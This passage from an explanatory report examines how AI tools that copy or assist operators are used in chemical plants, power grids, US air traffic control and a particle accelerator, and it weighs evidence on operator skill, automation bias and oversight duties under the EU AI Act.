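NTT Communications built software that copies operators more directly. According to its *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants*, the company first tried to reproduce a reactor's behaviour with machine learning, but the movements inside were too complex. It then trained models to imitate the operators, using data from past operations under different conditions. In tests, the models matched the operators' actions very closely. The company began selling the software in April 2022 to support manual operation, and by that December some chemical manufacturers had started feasibility tests.

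Engineers copy operators here because they can't model the reactor, which also makes the copy harder to check. Without a model, they can't reliably calculate what a proposed setting will do, so they can only compare it with what operators did in the past. Katashima and colleagues could test their correction for a clone because they worked with a simulated reactor.

NTT Communications' software gives the operator a reason for each predicted value, and the company expects these reasons to help train young staff. Passing on skills is one of its main aims because Japan's chemical industry is short of new operators. Koji Ito, who works on the software, concedes that software that copies human work can hardly control a plant better than people do. Goldberg's models did outperform the psychologists they copied, but only slightly. As of December 2022, the company still only planned its longer-term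 aim of having AI improve plant operation through dialogue with people, which would be mutual learning.

### A distillation column that learned in a simulator

Operators at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. The tower produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. They had to keep the liquid at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had not fully solved that problem. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, on how ENEOS and the control systems company Yokogawa automated the task:

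1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the software learned in it by trial and error.
2. Engineers examined the software's choices. If these were hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the software's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The software took control of the valves within fixed limits. Alarms and automatic safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the software off.

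Engineers had to define a score for good control, including how to weigh a steady level against saved heat, because the software did not copy operators' decisions. In the companies' announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology considers the design of this score the key to the method (Yokogawa, 2023). Inverse reinforcement learning would have involved an attempt to infer the same trade-off from the operators' valve settings.

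Operators learned about the software during the six-month review. Sakura says that the long period reduced the risk and helped them understand and trust the model. It also gave them time to get used to accepting recommendations. How often they rejected them, and why, would help show whether they had learned to judge the software or just to trust it.

The first long test of direct control began on 17 January 2022. The software ran the tower for 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Operators making adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds of them in that time. Over the following year, the software continued to work as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the tower used about 40% less steam than under manual control. The software remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. By 2026, it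 had been in routine use for more than four years.

The figures come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa, which sells the technology, sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam saving was measured against earlier manual operation, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. Even so, a 40% saving is hard to explain by weather or a change in raw materials alone, and an AI that only copied the operators would have used about as much steam as they did. Years of routine use are also better evidence of reliability than a short trial.

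Yokogawa says that the software reduced operators' workload and stress. It also took away their regular practice at adjusting this tower's valves by hand, which they must do if they switch the software off and return to the conventional control system. Experienced staff have seldom needed this skill since 2022, and newer staff may never have used it on the real tower. Manual sessions on the existing simulator would be an inexpensive way to maintain it.

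### Several plans for a congested grid

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and in large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool proposes ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, and operators make the decision. The tool uses quality-diversity optimisation, which searches for a set of good plans that differ from one another, and displays evidence for and against each plan.

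Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, argue that this approach uses operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. The argument is plausible, because an operator with three plans on the screen has to compare them instead of just pressing "accept". But to find out whether operators notice flawed plans, researchers would have to include some in a test.

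GridOptions does not learn from its users. Koster and colleagues, two of whom work at TenneT, write that information flows only from the tool to the operator. An operator who knows about a worn breaker can reject a plan that uses it, but the next search may well produce the same plan again.

To design a more equal exchange, the team asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room. The operators' decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. The researchers then sketched three ways of working:

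| | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| During an outage | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Quickly finds plans to relieve the overload |
| Later the same day | Fixes part of a plan and weighs cost against risk | Searches for actions to deal with what remains |
| The day before | Picks out forecasts that disagree | Tests which plans work under more than one forecast |

In these designs, operators guide the search while it runs. This collaboration is useful, but the software would learn from it only if engineers stored the operators' instructions and used them for later training. These instructions could be more informative than an ordinary action log. An operator who keeps the layout of one substation fixed and asks for alternatives elsewhere reveals a preference that the final switching command might not show.

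### SMART in American air traffic control

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, a tool for planning traffic flows, around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route centres that November. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how it works. The software combines about 200 data streams to predict where traffic will build up. FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

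Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Ryan writes that local management decides whether to carry out a recommendation. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, attributes the choice to local controllers. The difference matters for studying reliance because if a manager accepts a new route, the controller may see only a different flow of traffic and never judge the proposal.

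Ryan's list of inputs includes weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing, but not controllers' past decisions. These accounts give no sign that SMART learns from what controllers accept or decline. The people who check its output do not handle the resulting traffic, so a controller's feedback on a bad recommendation would have to pass through several offices before anyone could use it to improve the software.

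According to the FAA, SMART has helped to find new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is about 30 hours saved in total, from fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between the launch and the announcement of the national extension. The savings may be real, but 180 flights are too few to show much about rare errors. The figures also don't show how many recommendations people declined, or whether any rerouting made work harder for controllers in the next sector.

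According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or introduction. In October, 25 members of Congress asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for going nationwide. If that evaluation began at the launch, the FAA announced the extension to all 22 centers 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. Ryan reports that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics doubt the priorities and say SMART won't solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

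The union's complaint matters practically as well as politically, because controllers know which reroutes create awkward crossings or extra calls to pilots, and much of that knowledge may be missing from the data. SMART does not appear to learn from controllers' decisions, so consultation is one of the few ways for that knowledge to reach SMART's designers.

### What accelerator logs leave out

Researchers at SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, have studied both the logs and the people who write them. SLAC's operators run a particle accelerator that produces X-ray pulses for experiments. One of their main tasks is to make the beam brighter by adjusting 27 parameters, such as magnet settings. There are far too many possible sequences of adjustments to try them all. The equipment also drifts, so a solution that worked yesterday may fail today.

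*Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,088 text entries written by 67 operators. The researchers selected them from about 350,000 entries from 2009 to 2022 because they were similar enough to a training article on tuning. For each level of experience, the researchers drew a network in which two parameters are linked more strongly the more often they appear in the same entry.

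Novices and experts divided the parameters into nearly the same three groups: one for steering the beam, one for its energy and compression, and one for everything else. But novices most strongly linked two parameters that are close together in the machine. Experts most strongly linked two whose devices are more than a mile apart, because compressing the beam at one point changes how it enters the magnets much further on. Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025) analysed these logs again in *Reversing the Lens* and found a larger difference between novices and operators with one to four years' experience than between that middle group and the experts.

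The networks don't show which operators achieved a brighter beam, or how quickly, because the researchers had no performance measurements for the entries. The selection of entries may also have favoured one way of working, since the team used an article written by expert operators to find relevant ones. A parameter that novices mention often may be one that experts no longer bother to write down.

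Rahman and colleagues warn that the logs omit most of the machine's state and most conversations in the control room. Operators record their actions as well as they can, but they vary in what they include and in how much detail. Experts also guide what novices do and log, so a novice's entry may partly record an expert's decision. The logs can also omit the operator's goal. The team studied attempts to make the beam brighter, but operators may put equipment limits or people's safety first.

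These written logs have different gaps from the French grid archive, which records the system's state but not operators' reasons. Combining the two would help, although neither captures everything operators noticed or discussed before they acted.

The SLAC team went into the control room to fill some of the gaps. *Humans in the loop* (Sundermier, 2025) describes how the researchers recorded screens, machine data and operators' actions during tuning sessions, then asked the operators to explain their decisions. Wan-Lin Hu, one of the researchers, says clicks are only part of the work, because operators also respond to what they see on several screens, coordinate with other people and change their approach as they go.

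In an interview after the session, an operator can explain why they switched from adjusting one magnet to another, a reason that a model of the clicks could only infer. But people don't always remember their reasons accurately, and they may behave differently when recorded. Researchers can check at least part of each explanation against the recordings, for example whether the reading an operator mentions was on the screen at the time.

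SLAC is using the findings to improve its training programme, which used to rely heavily on practical experience and informal advice. Newcomers can therefore learn from experienced operators' logs without an AI that imitates those operators. The team hopes to explore AI teammates later.

### What companies count

The results from working plants mostly concern interventions, staffing and output, such as steam flow, exhaust gases, product quality and fuel. These measures show whether a plant ran well, and the evidence from ENEOS and the incinerators suggests that software can match or improve on routine manual control. None of the published figures measures how well operators perform without the software or how they respond when it fails.

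A fall in manual actions is especially easy to misread. Suppose two incinerators each used to need 100 corrections a week. With new software, the first needs only 20, and operators make all 20. The second still needs 40, but operators have stopped watching closely and notice only half of the situations that need correcting. Both plants would report an 80% reduction in manual actions. To tell them apart, engineers would have to check whether combustion got worse when nobody acted.

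The percentages from different companies are also hard to compare. A plant with poor conventional controls has more manual work to eliminate, and one company may count each setting change while another counts a series of changes as one intervention. So the 86.4% at Mito and Mitsubishi's 76% don't mean that Hitachi Zosen's system is better.

Companies could learn something about operators' skill from data they already have. If an incinerator's software is off 6% of the time, operators control a furnace that runs all year manually for about 525 hours. Engineers could compare how steady the steam was in those hours from year to year. They would have to separate planned manual periods from faults, because operators who take over only when something has gone wrong will look less skilful than they are. Regular drills with the same simulated failure would measure skill more clearly.

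Published cases probably also give too favourable a picture. A company has more reason to announce a system that ran for four years than one that operators switched off after a month. The reports show what is possible at well-chosen plants, but not how often such projects succeed.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, so the Act may cover some grid software. Its preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. A program that warns of dangerous overloads seems closer to this description than one that looks for cheaper ways to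 redispatch power stations. This list does not include air traffic control or railways.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also inform workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work, which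 is less than the consultation the American controllers' union wanted.

Article 15 requires developers of software that keeps learning from its users to reduce the risk that biased output influences the system's later input. This problem arises when engineers retrain a model on decisions it has shaped. Recording whether advice was on the screen would be a natural first step towards meeting this duty.

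The right to overrule a system helps operators only if they have the time and knowledge to use it. At Landesbergen, a dispatcher with a stop button would still have needed a load-flow calculation to know that the coupling would make things worse. At a plant with one operator per shift, an operator who stops the software must take over its work immediately. Awareness of automation bias also offers only modest protection, since practice alone did not remove complacency in experiments.

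The Act requires competence but does not require regular tests of whether operators can run the plant without AI. A company might try to meet the requirement with a course on the software and its known weaknesses. A yearly exercise in which operators face wrong proposals from the software and then work with it switched off would be much better evidence that they can oversee it.
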